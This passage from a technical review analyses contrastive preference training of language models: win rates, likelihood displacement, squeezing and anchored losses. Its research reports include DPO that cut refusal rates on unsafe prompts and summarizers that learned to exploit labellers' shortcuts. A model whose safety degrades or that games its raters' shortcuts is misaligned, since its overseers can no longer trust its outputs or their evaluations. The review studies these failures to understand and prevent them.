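The large OpenLlama gains are very unlikely to be due to chance in which outputs GPT-3.5 judged, but the gains on GPT2-XL and on Wikipedia text could be. This check may be too strict, because both models answered the same instructions and probably tended to win on the same ones. If their wins had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall to 1.6 points and the GPT2-XL gain would be 2.2 standard errors. Comparing the two models' results prompt by prompt would settle this, but Feng and colleagues report only totals.

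The check is too lenient in another way, because it doesn't account for how much the results vary between training runs. The paper gives one score per setting and no measure of that variation.

For model samples, ranking contributed 8.3 of the 13.8 points, or 60% of the gain. Without ranking, training with 11 model samples did about as well as DPO with a single negative, though DPO ran for 1,000 steps and the unranked training for only 200. In the mixture, ranking contributed 3.2 of 8.6 points. A larger effect on model samples would make sense if many of them are false negatives, because the mixture contains fewer good answers that are wrongly treated as negatives. But the difference between the two ranking effects, 5.1 points, is only 1.6 standard errors.

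The step counts make it hard to say which kind of negative is best. Ranked model samples beat the ranked mixture by 3.5 points after a fifth as many steps, and Feng and colleagues do not report results for either model at the other's step count. Computation per step also differs between training methods. The model processes about 154,000 continuations in 200 steps of CPO with 11 negatives, compared with 64,000 in 1,000 steps of next-token training.

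A separate experiment compared three kinds of negative under equal conditions. OpenLlama had 1,000 steps of next-token training and then 200 steps of ranked CPO with four negatives per prompt. In the earlier draft, the win rates were 60.1% for truncation negatives, 59.9% for batch negatives and 56.7% for token-resampled negatives. The largest gap is about 1.5 standard errors, so the order is uncertain. All three are close to the ranked mixture's 60.8%, which took 11 negatives and five times as many CPO steps. This suggests the exact recipe matters little, at least for this judge.

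The results for weight averaging are weaker still. Feng and colleagues compared values of $\alpha$ on the same scores they report, and describe no separate prompts for choosing among them. If six models had the same true win rate, the best of their six scores would on average exceed it by about two points. On OpenLlama, the best of six values beat the unaveraged CPO model by only 1.2 points. On GPT2-XL, all four scores lie within 1.1 points of one another. The best $\alpha$ was 0.1 for OpenLlama and 0.7 for GPT2-XL. Feng and colleagues conjecture from this that more capable models benefit more from CPO, but the differences in score are too small to support a pattern.

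### What GPT-3.5 compared

The next-token models already won about half of their comparisons with the dataset's answers. In the earlier draft, the next-token baseline won 49.7% of the time when the program sampled from the 50 most probable tokens. This figure is the most relevant to false negatives because the same setting produced the autoregressive negatives. At face value, it means that about half of those negatives were at least as helpful as the answers that training treated as better. The proportion could differ on the training prompts, whose answers the model had already seen.

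The figure may be unreliable because, as Feng and colleagues point out, GPT models favour answers in certain positions. They compared both models with the dataset's answer, reasoning that the bias would affect both equally, but did not judge each pair in both orders to remove it. The difference between two models is therefore meaningful, but each win rate is uncertain. For example, if the dataset's answer always came first and the judge picked the first answer regardless of content on 40% of prompts, a model whose answers were as good as the dataset's would win only 30% of the time. Measured differences between models would also be two-fifths smaller than the real ones.

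The judge clearly didn't choose at random, since the garbled output of scheduled sampling won only 8.6% of the time. It is less clear whether the judge favored quality or length, because CPO's answers seemed more detailed and the win rates were not corrected for length, as they can be in AlpacaEval 2.

The DPO row in the results comes from training on preference pairs that no human judged. The preferred answer was always the dataset's. To make the rejected answers, Feng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 each instruction with its true answer and asked for a response that was "not helpful". For the question about when Virgin Australia started operating, GPT-3.5 wrote that the airline "definitely exists and has airplanes that fly to different places".

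Since CPO with one negative is the same as DPO, the row compares using 11 negatives with using one deliberately bad answer from another model, and the best CPO results also used ranking. Feng and colleagues suggest that DPO did poorly because a model learns little from an irrelevant answer, whereas a toxic one clearly shows it what to avoid. On GPT2-XL, DPO lowered the win rate by 8.8 points, which suggests that such pairs can also do harm. These results don't show how CPO would compare with DPO on human preference labels.

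### Wikipedia text

The other task was to continue a Wikipedia passage from its first 15%. Feng and colleagues trained OpenLlama with four ranked batch negatives per prompt, then had GPT-3.5 again choose between each continuation and the true one. They also computed MAUVE, which clusters the embeddings of generated and human texts and compares how the two sets are distributed across the clusters. A score of 1 means the distributions match.

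| Model | Win rate | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token only | 50.8% | 0.524 |
| CPO only ($\alpha=0$) | 45.5% | 0.610 |
| Average, $\alpha=0.1$ | – | 0.627 |
| Average, $\alpha=0.3$ | – | 0.673 |
| Average, $\alpha=0.5$ | 50.5% | 0.645 |
| Average, $\alpha=0.7$ | 50.0% | 0.651 |
| Average, $\alpha=0.9$ | 53.8% | 0.668 |

CPO alone lowered the win rate by 5.3 points, or 2.4 standard errors, but raised MAUVE. These results could both occur if the next-token model overused text that could follow many different prompts. Batch negatives should make such text less probable, so CPO would make the collection as a whole more like Wikipedia, even if individual passages became less accurate or harder to follow.

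Feng and colleagues blame the lower win rate on negatives that are noisy because the prompt contains so little of the passage. They could have tested this with longer prompts.

The reported three-point improvement comes from $\alpha=0.9$, which gives the next-token model's parameters a weight of 0.9 and the CPO model's a weight of 0.1. This was the best of four values, and if all four models were equally good, the top score would still be 1.6 points too high on average. The MAUVE scores are also odd, because moving a tenth of the way from the next-token model to the CPO model raised MAUVE from 0.524 to 0.668, but moving the rest of the way lowered it to 0.610. Either a very small change in the parameters has most of the effect or the scores are noisy. Repeated samples from the same models would show which explanation is right.

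### Rewarding similarity to a reference answer

Nobody seems to have published a replication of CPO on larger models. However, researchers have since tested the idea behind the ranking, that an answer is better the more it resembles a known good one, on models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used the good answer, called the reference, to score the model's samples but did not rank it against them.

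Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used BLEU, one of the measures that the CPO draft had rejected. Let $p_n$ be the share of $n$-word sequences in an answer that also occur in the reference, $c$ the length of the answer and $r$ the length of the reference. With the usual equal weights,

$$\text{BLEU}=\min\big(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\big)\cdot\exp\left(\frac14\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\right),$$

where the first factor penalizes answers shorter than the reference.

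The researchers first checked how often BLEU agreed with people's choices between two chatbot answers, using about 900 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers. Always choosing the longer answer agreed with the users 65.1% of the time. BLEU with five machine-written references reached 74.2%, and two strong reward models reached 76.7% and 77.6%. BERTScore and a version of ROUGE did about as well as BLEU. Agreement was poor in mathematics, where correct answers can look quite different.

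Chang and colleagues then trained models with BLEU as the reward. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The ranked CPO loss begins similarly, by making roughly the top half of the candidates more likely. The table gives average scores on four instruction-following tests graded by GPT-4.1-mini.

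| Training on 5,000 prompts | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT on the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU as the reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU came within 2.4 points of the reward model on both Qwen models and slightly outscored it on Llama, where plain SFT did better than either. The results with random rewards show that the gains did not come just from practice at generating answers. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them, and rated the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases.

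RefAlign, the method introduced in *Learning from Reference Answers* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), compares answers with references using BERTScore, which uses embeddings to match each word of the reference with its closest counterpart in the answer. RefAlign raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 17.1% to 31.5%, while SFT on the same references reached 21.0%. It raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 26.0% to 38.9%, while SFT reached 32.5%. In earlier work, DPO on pairs labelled by a preference model had reached 26.8% with Mistral and 40.3% with Llama. The comparison with DPO is confounded because a 70-billion-parameter model wrote RefAlign's references.

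In a side experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared several similarity measures on 83 questions asking for harmful help, counting how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to those of a model trained with RLHF. With BERTScore, the trained model won 48.2% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 49.4% on helpfulness. With EmbedLlama, another embedding-based measure, it won only 20.5% and 22.0%. EmbedLlama also led to answers less than half as long, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the choice of measure can matter a great deal, and CPO's results cover only cosine similarity.

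*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the comparison closest to ranked CPO, because its models had already trained on the references before any ranking. After SFT on answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, each model wrote five new answers to each of 60,000 prompts. DPO then trained it to prefer the best of the five to the worst. Only the method of choosing the best and worst varied. The scores below are win rates against GPT-4's answers, with a length correction on AlpacaEval.

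| How DPO's pairs were chosen | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO, SFT only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE similarity | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore similarity | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| The model as judge, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| The model as judge, with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
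| Trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

The paper's intervals are under one point either way on AlpacaEval and mostly two to three on Arena-Hard. Ranking by similarity improved on SFT in every column, so the model learned something from the references that it had not learned by imitating them. But on AlpacaEval, the gain was at most about a third of the reward model's. Letting the model judge its own answers worked better than ranking by similarity, even without a reference.

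This result is less favourable to similarity than the BLEU results, possibly because the models started from different points. The Qwen models in *BLEUBERI* had not yet trained on the references, so rewarding similarity to the references could also teach what SFT would have taught. CPO starts after SFT on the same answers, as Shi and colleagues do, so its ranking probably adds less.

The usefulness of similarity also depends on the quality of the reference. When Chang and colleagues used a single reference from a model with half a billion parameters, BLEU matched users' preferences 60.9% of the time, less often than always choosing the longer answer. People wrote Dolly's answers, but GPT-3.5 rated the next-token model's answers above them about half the time. On prompts where the dataset's answer is the weaker one, ranked CPO still trains the model most strongly toward that answer and the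 samples most similar to it.

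## When lowering the negatives also lowers the true text

The CPO loss depends only on the gap between the true continuation and the negatives, so it can fall while both become less probable. The next table extends the earlier worked example, with $K=12$ and $\beta=5$, to an invented prompt with short answers. The starting model gives the true answer and each of the 11 negatives a probability of 4%.

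| State | True answer | All 11 negatives | Every other answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.0% | 44.0% | 52.0% | 2.48 |
| True +0.2, negatives −0.2 | 4.9% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 0.91 |
| True −0.2, negatives −0.6 | 3.3% | 24.1% | 72.6% | 0.91 |

The probability of answers outside the comparison differs by 13.5 percentage points between the last two rows, and the loss does not determine whether those answers are good.

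### How a step meant to raise the true text can lower it

Part of every CPO update pushes up the probability of the true continuation. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that one DPO step makes an answer more probable exactly when its real chance of winning exceeds the chance the current model implies. The true continuation always wins, so its probability should always rise. But in that analysis, an answer that never appears in the data gets no update, whereas a real network uses the same parameters to produce every answer, so an update for one answer can change the others. In Ren and Sutherland's *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024), for example, a step that teaches a network to label one image of a handwritten digit as a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for similar-looking images of a 9.

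For CPO, the effect follows from the update derived earlier. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)$. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the log-probability of the true text by about

$$\eta\beta\sum_{j=2}^{K}p_j\big(\|g_1\|^2-\langle g_1,g_j\rangle\big).$$

The true text loses probability if the overlap between its gradient and the negatives' gradients, $\langle g_1,g_j\rangle$, is on average larger than $\|g_1\|^2$. This can happen only if at least one negative has a larger gradient than the true text. Long texts and improbable texts tend to have large gradients, so the riskiest negative resembles the true text but is longer or less probable.

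### The decline under SPIN

Wang and colleagues found that the implicit rewards of both the dataset's answers and the generated answers fell during SPIN's first round. The margin between them grew only because the rewards of the generated answers fell faster. Under SPACE, which scores the two kinds of answer separately, the rewards of the dataset's answers rose.

Wang and colleagues interpret the decline as the model gradually losing its ability to write high-quality answers, but their benchmark scores don't show this. SPIN's average rose in that round for both starting models. A long answer whose log-probability falls from −60 to −62 was already unlikely to appear word for word, so the harm depends on which answers gain the probability.

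### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied which answers gain probability when the preferred answers lose it. They call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls while the loss also falls. The displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

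In their simplest experiment, the prompt contains a statement and the model says in one token whether it agrees. After one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, the model was trained with DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained include |
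|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 96% to 27% | "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% to 1% | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% to 44% | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% to 3% | "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% to 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The probability mostly went to other spellings of the preferred token when the two tokens had opposite meanings, but it often went to the opposite answer when they had similar meanings.

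Razin and colleagues explain this with the vectors that a language model uses to score tokens. Training the model to prefer one token to another moves its internal state towards the difference between their vectors, which changes every token's score in proportion to its vector's overlap with that difference. Consider an invented example with two dimensions, agreement and informality, where "Yes" is $(1,1)$, "No" is $(-1,1)$ and "Never" is $(-1.5,0)$. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state towards $(0.5,1)$. This difference has an overlap of 1.5 with "Yes" and 0.5 with "No", because subtracting "Never" removes the disagreement that the two tokens share. If the model starts with 85% on "No", 10% on "Yes" and 5% on "Never", a small step in this direction raises the probability of "Yes" and slightly lowers that of "No".

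The same thing happened with whole answers, where it was harmful. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. A judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on unseen prompts.

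For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another. Breaking ties at random led to similar results. Self-generated negatives can produce the same kind of pair when the dataset's answer is a refusal and the model also refuses. Nobody seems to have measured refusal rates after SPIN or CPO, so the danger with those methods is only inferred.

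### Predicting which pairs cause it

Razin and colleagues derive a score for predicting displacement from the network's internal states. Let $P$ be the sum of the states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and $N$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score, which they call CHES, is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle P,N\rangle-\|P\|^2.$$

They trained models with DPO on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, with each group at a different level of the score. The probability of the preferred answers fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in those with the lowest scores. The number of edits separating the two answers barely predicted these changes. This may not contradict the near-copy problem, because different language models wrote UltraFeedback's answers, so the dataset probably has few pairs that differ in only one or two words. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement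 on test prompts too, and also attributes it to similarity between the two answers.

Filtering the pairs by a length-corrected version of the score fixed the refusal problem. DPO raised refusal rates when it trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell when more pairs were kept. Computing the score takes one pass through the network and no labels, so a program could apply it to self-generated negatives.

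### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland describe what happens when training lowers the probability of text that the model already assigns low probability. A language model computes a score for every token, then exponentiates and rescales the scores into probabilities. Gradient steps that lower one token's log-probability lower its score and raise each other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable of the other tokens gains the most.

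The table shows one step of size one on four invented tokens.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| B | 25% | 20.3% | 8.5% |
| C | 14% | 10.2% | 11.6% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by only 0.8 percentage points, but A's probability rises by 9.2 points. Nearly all of that gain comes from B and C, which training did not target. If B is the next word of the true text, the true text becomes less probable. When training pushes down B instead, 86% of A's gain comes from B.

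Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple classifier that training against a token always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most probable other token. When they ran DPO on answers collected in advance, the preferred and rejected answers both lost probability, as did every similar answer they tracked. The lost probability may go to repeated phrases, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also links negative gradients to more repetition.

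The decline was worse after longer SFT. That could matter for CPO, since Feng and colleagues ran 2,000 steps of next-token training, or about 17 passes over their Dolly examples.

### Which negatives are most exposed

These mechanisms should affect the four kinds of negative differently. The predictions below are inferences from the formulas, because nobody has tracked the probability of the true text separately for each kind.

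Squeezing disappears wherever the true text and the negative have the same preceding words, so it can begin only after the two texts diverge. Let $\pi$ be the list of token probabilities at such a point, and let $e_{\text{true}}$ and $e_{\text{neg}}$ have a one for the respective next token and zeros elsewhere. The upward push on the scores is $e_{\text{true}}-\pi$ and the downward push is $-(e_{\text{neg}}-\pi)$. Their sum is $e_{\text{true}}-e_{\text{neg}}$, so the $\pi$ term that favours probable tokens cancels.

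**Truncation negatives** never reach that stage, because their last token, the end-of-sequence token, follows words that also occur in the true text. There is therefore no squeezing, even though stopping there is very improbable. Their CHES score is also low. If $R$ is the sum of the states for the rest of the true text, then $P=N+R$ and the score is $-\langle P,R\rangle$. Razin and colleagues found that the states of different answers nearly always have positive inner products, which would make this score negative.

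Token-resampled negatives have almost the same internal states as the true text, so their score is close to zero, the highest possible value when $P$ and $N$ have equal magnitude. Similarity should therefore be the biggest problem for these negatives, which agrees with the near-copy analysis. Squeezing should be milder, because the model draws the new tokens from its own probabilities.

Batch negatives should cause the most squeezing. When "The capital of the United States is Washington, DC" follows a question about an airline, for example, "capital" is a very unlikely second word. Later words are easy to predict from earlier ones, so the squeezing should be strongest near the start. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, also links the effect to easy negatives. The loss on pairs with easy negatives is small, but DPO often still pushes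 the rejected answer down too hard.

Batch negatives also risk lowering the probability of the true text, because each one is the true continuation of another prompt. Razin and colleagues show that a preferred answer's probability falls further if the answer also appears as the rejected answer to other prompts.

Autoregressive negatives are probable under the model, so they should cause little squeezing. Ren and Sutherland list SPIN among the DPO variants that reduce it. The decline that Wang and colleagues measured therefore probably comes more from similarity between the answers, or from the low $\beta$ that SPIN normally uses. At CPO's $\beta=5$, the push against the negatives fades much sooner, so it should cause less damage.

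### What the remedies change in the loss

Most remedies make the loss depend on the true text's probability itself as well as on the gap. The table shows the values of several losses for the two states from the start of this section, again with $\beta=5$. Only differences within a row are meaningful, and lower is better.

| Loss | True +0.2, negatives −0.2 | True −0.2, negatives −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
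| CPO | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| CPO with a next-token term of weight 1 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| Noise-contrastive alignment (NCA) | 0.71 | 1.38 |
| APO-zero, one negative | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| APO-down, one negative | −0.15 | −0.61 |

The next-token term adds $-\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)$ to the loss, and the table includes only its change since the start. In the refusal experiment, adding such a term to DPO prevented refusal rates from falling, though filtering the pairs raised them further. Feng and colleagues' weight averaging also moves the model back towards next-token training, but only after CPO has finished.

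NCA and SPACE score the true text and the negatives separately. Wang and colleagues also ran self-play with two other losses that depend only on the gap between the two scores. With SimPO's loss, GSM8K accuracy fell from a peak of 41.5% to 34.4% by the fifth round. With IPO's loss, it stayed between 38.9% and 41.1%. This may be because IPO penalizes any departure from a fixed target gap, so training stops widening the gap once it reaches the target.

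### Anchored preference optimization

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argue that the right direction for the winner depends on whether it is better than what the model already writes. They propose two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(\hat r_w)+\sigma(\hat r_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma(\hat r_w)-\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l),$$

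where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser. APO-zero pushes the winner up and the loser down. APO-down lowers both and the loser more, for datasets whose winners are worse than the model's own answers. With self-generated negatives, that would apply to a strong model trained on an old dataset.

APO-zero's push on the winner is proportional to $\sigma(\hat r_w)\big(1-\sigma(\hat r_w)\big)$, which is largest when the winner's reward $\hat r_w$ is zero. If the reward falls to −2, this factor drops from 0.25 to 0.10. SPACE's push grows as the reward falls, so it does more than APO-zero to restore a true answer that has already lost probability.

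D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 32,000 prompts. In two of their datasets, they sampled the losing answer from the model itself. In one, GPT-4-turbo slightly revised that answer to make the winner. In the other, GPT-4-turbo wrote the winner from scratch, which is close to training with autoregressive negatives. The table shows how many points the best of 18 checkpoints gained or lost on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a test with known answers.

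| Training | Revised, June version | Revised, August version | From scratch, June version | From scratch, August version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the winners | +0.65 | +2.70 | +2.45 | +5.05 |
| DPO | +0.55 | +5.05 | −5.00 | −3.10 |
| APO-zero | +7.65 | +5.95 | −1.70 | −4.85 |
| APO-down | −1.05 | −1.20 | −6.50 | +1.65 |

On the revised answers, APO-zero beat DPO by 7.1 points on one version of the test and by 0.9 on the other. Neither APO loss matched SFT on the answers written from scratch, so anchoring did not make those pairs useful.

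The probabilities of 100 held-out pairs changed in much the same way on both datasets, although the test scores were very different. Under DPO, the rewards rose briefly and then dropped. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that the content of the differences mattered, because a revision mostly changes what needs improving, while two independent answers also differ in ways unrelated to quality. A falling true-text probability is therefore, on its own, a poor guide to whether training is helping. The result counts against autoregressive negatives, but the starting model had already had preference training, unlike the SFT models that gained from SPIN.

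### Bidirectional negative feedback

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *As Simple as Fine-tuning*, trace the instability to the logarithm. Whether training raises or lowers a token's probability $\pi$, the gradient on the token's score has size $1-\pi$. The gradient therefore shrinks as training makes a token more probable, but grows as training makes it less probable. DPO limits this growth only through the gap between the two answers.

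Their bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss weakens the push in both directions. Once a token's probability is below its reference value $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the push becomes

$$\pi\,\frac{1-\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}},$$

divided by the length of the answer. For a token that starts at 20%, the push is 0.80 at first and 0.08 once the probability has fallen to 2%. Under the plain logarithm it would have risen to 0.98. The other tokens still gain in proportion to their probabilities, so BNF doesn't change the pattern of squeezing, but it makes the effect fade.

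BNF needs only a good or bad label for each answer, not pairs of answers, and self-generated negatives provide these labels automatically. But when the negatives are truncated copies of the true text, dividing by length would make training lower the probability of the opening they share, because each token has more weight in the shorter text.

Mao and colleagues tested BNF on pairs that a reward model had chosen from each model's own answers. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Xu and colleagues' loss, which comes from machine translation, is the one with a next-token term.

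| Training | Arena-Hard, length-adjusted | GSM8K | Code reasoning | MMLU-redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9 | 78.5 | 38.1 | 62.4 |
| DPO | 60.4 | 70.5 | 31.8 | 56.4 |
| SimPO | 52.2 | 56.6 | 32.6 | 55.0 |
| Xu and colleagues' loss | 44.6 | 79.2 | 38.7 | 63.5 |
| BNF | 54.8 | 77.0 | 35.4 | 61.4 |

BNF kept most of DPO's gain in chat and lost much less in mathematics. The loss with the next-token term preserved mathematics performance even better but gained only about 40% as much in chat as DPO. On Mistral-7B, however, BNF scored lower than DPO on GSM8K, at 39.7% compared with 42.2%.

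The clearest failure of DPO came from training only on mathematics. Mao and colleagues had models answer 12,800 problems 16 times each and paired correct answers with incorrect ones. With DPO, accuracy on GSM8K rose slightly, then dropped sharply. It did not collapse with BNF or with Xu and colleagues' loss.

Mao and colleagues attribute the drop in the true text's probability to pairs that differ in a single token, such as "3 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 5 = 7". If training moves the two from equal probability to 80% and 5%, the gap in log-probability is only 2.8 (they give 1.2 because they use base-10 logarithms). At $\beta=0.1$, the factor that scales DPO's gradient has then fallen only from 0.50 to 0.43, so training keeps lowering the wrong answer even though its probability is already just 5%. At CPO's $\beta=5$, the factor would be almost zero.

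*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses the squeezing effect in DPO using Ren and Sutherland's simplified classifier, treating the push on the rejected answer as gradient descent with a negative learning rate. Its remedy is to change the optimizer to sharpness-aware minimization, which computes each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher and so favours solutions that small changes do not disrupt. The loss can therefore stay the same, which means it still allows the probability of the true text to rise or fall.

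## What human preference labels supply that these negatives do not

The remedies for falling probabilities change how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each text, but the dataset's text is still the preferred one in every comparison. The model therefore learns which texts are more likely to come from the dataset than from the procedure that made the negatives. A human preference label instead records which of two outputs a rater prefers, and neither output has to resemble anything in the dataset.

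### Two groups of raters

In an invented example, the prompt is "Is it worth repairing a ten-year-old washing machine?" and the dataset's answer is "It depends on what the repair costs." The model usually writes one of two other answers. Answer A is "No, put the money towards a new one." Answer B describes how long machines last, what common parts cost and how much energy a new model would save, and leaves the decision to the reader. There are two groups of raters: 80% of one group prefer A because they want a decision, and 80% of the other prefer B because they want to decide for themselves.

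| Training | True text | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Dataset | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| CPO, for either group | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| DPO on the first group's labels | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| DPO on the second group's labels | 20% | 16% | 64% |

The CPO row gives the optimum, which is the data distribution when $\beta=1$ and samples from the starting model are unrestricted. The DPO rows also use $\beta=1$ and assume that training leaves the true text at 20%, since the labels compare only A and B. When 80% of raters prefer A, the Bradley–Terry formula requires an implicit reward gap of $\log 4$, so A becomes four times as probable as B.

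CPO produces the same model for both groups of raters because the prompt, the true text and the negatives are the same. Changing $\beta$ or the number or kind of negatives wouldn't make the models differ, since none of these depends on the raters. The ranked loss orders A and B by their similarity to the true text, so the order is also the same for both groups. If A and B never occurred in the dataset, the optimum would give both a probability of zero and contain no information about which is better.

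Preference labels distinguish two groups of annotators only if someone records who gave each label. Suppose 80% of the first group and 20% of the second prefer answer A to answer B. If 70% of the labels come from the first group, the pooled preference for A is $0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2=62\%$. DPO then makes A about 1.6 times as probable as B, even though most of the second group prefers B.

Real raters differ too. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Carelessness or unclear instructions may explain some of that gap, but a model trained on the researchers' own labels would clearly have learned something different.

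Written answers also express preferences. Zeng and colleagues treat a demonstration as the writer's choice of one answer over all the others they could have given. Under that assumption, one can estimate a reward from demonstrations alone. If the second group had written the dataset, its answers would look more like B, and training on self-generated negatives would favour B. The method therefore transmits the preferences of whoever wrote the dataset.

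However, the estimate assumes that the writer knew all the available answers, a limitation Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. People can often recognize a better answer than they could write. A rater needs to consider only the texts on the screen, which can include answers that no writer in the dataset would have thought of.

### Refusals, trade-offs and missing references

If someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix and the dataset's answer is a refusal, training treats a helpful safety warning from the model as a negative. Human raters might prefer the warning. They might also prefer a refusal that gives a reason and suggests where to get help over a bare refusal, even if the model wrote both.

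Even tests of safe behaviour depend on human judgement. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, uses programs to check its 160 prompts on following precise instructions and majority voting for its 183 mathematics prompts. For its 450 safety prompts, it relies on rubrics and human annotation.

Suppose raters' reward is $r=a\,u+b\,v$, where $u$ measures an answer's usefulness and $v$ its safety. If the true text is both more useful and safer than every negative, it has the higher reward for any positive $a$ and $b$, so the pairs also contain no information about how much usefulness people would give up for safety.

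Comparisons in which the two qualities conflict do reveal this. If 73% of raters prefer an answer that is two units more useful and one unit less safe, then $2a-b=1$. If they split evenly over an answer that is one unit more useful and one unit less safe, then $a=b$. Together, the two equations give $a=b=1$. This assumes that all raters share one reward, but the washing-machine example shows that they may not.

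Some prompts have no good reference. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) considers web documents whose opening and continuation are both unsafe. CPO would make the unsafe continuation the winner. Deleting these documents avoids this, but Tan and colleagues point out that the model then never learns to steer an unsafe opening towards a safe continuation. A rater could compare two attempts at a safe continuation even when the dataset has none.

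### Early evidence that labels can go beyond references

In an older experiment, Ziegler and colleagues compared human labels with a signal that could replace them. They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a positive tone. One version learned from 5,000 human choices. Another learned from the scores of a sentiment classifier, which needed no new labels because it had been trained on Amazon reviews. Raters preferred the version trained on human choices in 77% of contexts.

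The classifier had learned from product reviews, so some of its disadvantage probably came from applying it to fiction. Hired labellers from the same company supplied both the training labels and the final judgements, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that a model can do well in such a test by exploiting quirks of the labelling process. Still, the result illustrates how much an automatic score for roughly the right quality can differ from what people would choose.

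In Ziegler and colleagues' summarization experiments, labellers preferred the trained models' summaries to the human-written references, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. The models had also learned to copy whole sentences. The researchers suggest that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and that some labellers may have used it as a quick check for accuracy. The labels trained the models to write summaries that labellers preferred to the references, partly by rewarding output that suited the labellers' shortcuts.

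In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) followed this up with larger models and closer supervision of the labellers. People preferred the resulting summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written reference summaries. CPO or SPIN on the same data would always have treated the reference as the better summary, even when readers thought it was worse.

These models are old, and a Reddit user's summary is easier to beat than an expert's. Self-Contrast's model also beat its dataset's answers without new labels, perhaps by overshooting them. But raters choose the direction in which a model moves only when it is trained on their labels.

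People can also label a model's new outputs as it changes. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model to summarize Reddit posts using fresh labels on its latest outputs, and another using only labels on the original model's outputs. Labellers preferred the first model's summaries 71% of the time. SPIN also generates new negatives from the latest model, but nobody judges whether its outputs have become better than the dataset's responses.

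### Preferences already inside the positives

Methods that need no new labels may still use existing ones. The table shows where the true continuations came from in the main experiments so far.

| True continuations | Method | How preferences entered |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Self-Contrast | People had chosen each answer over another |
| Nectar | Self-Contrast | Each answer ranked first of seven |
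| UltraFeedback | Discriminative fine-tuning | GPT-4's ratings had picked the winners |
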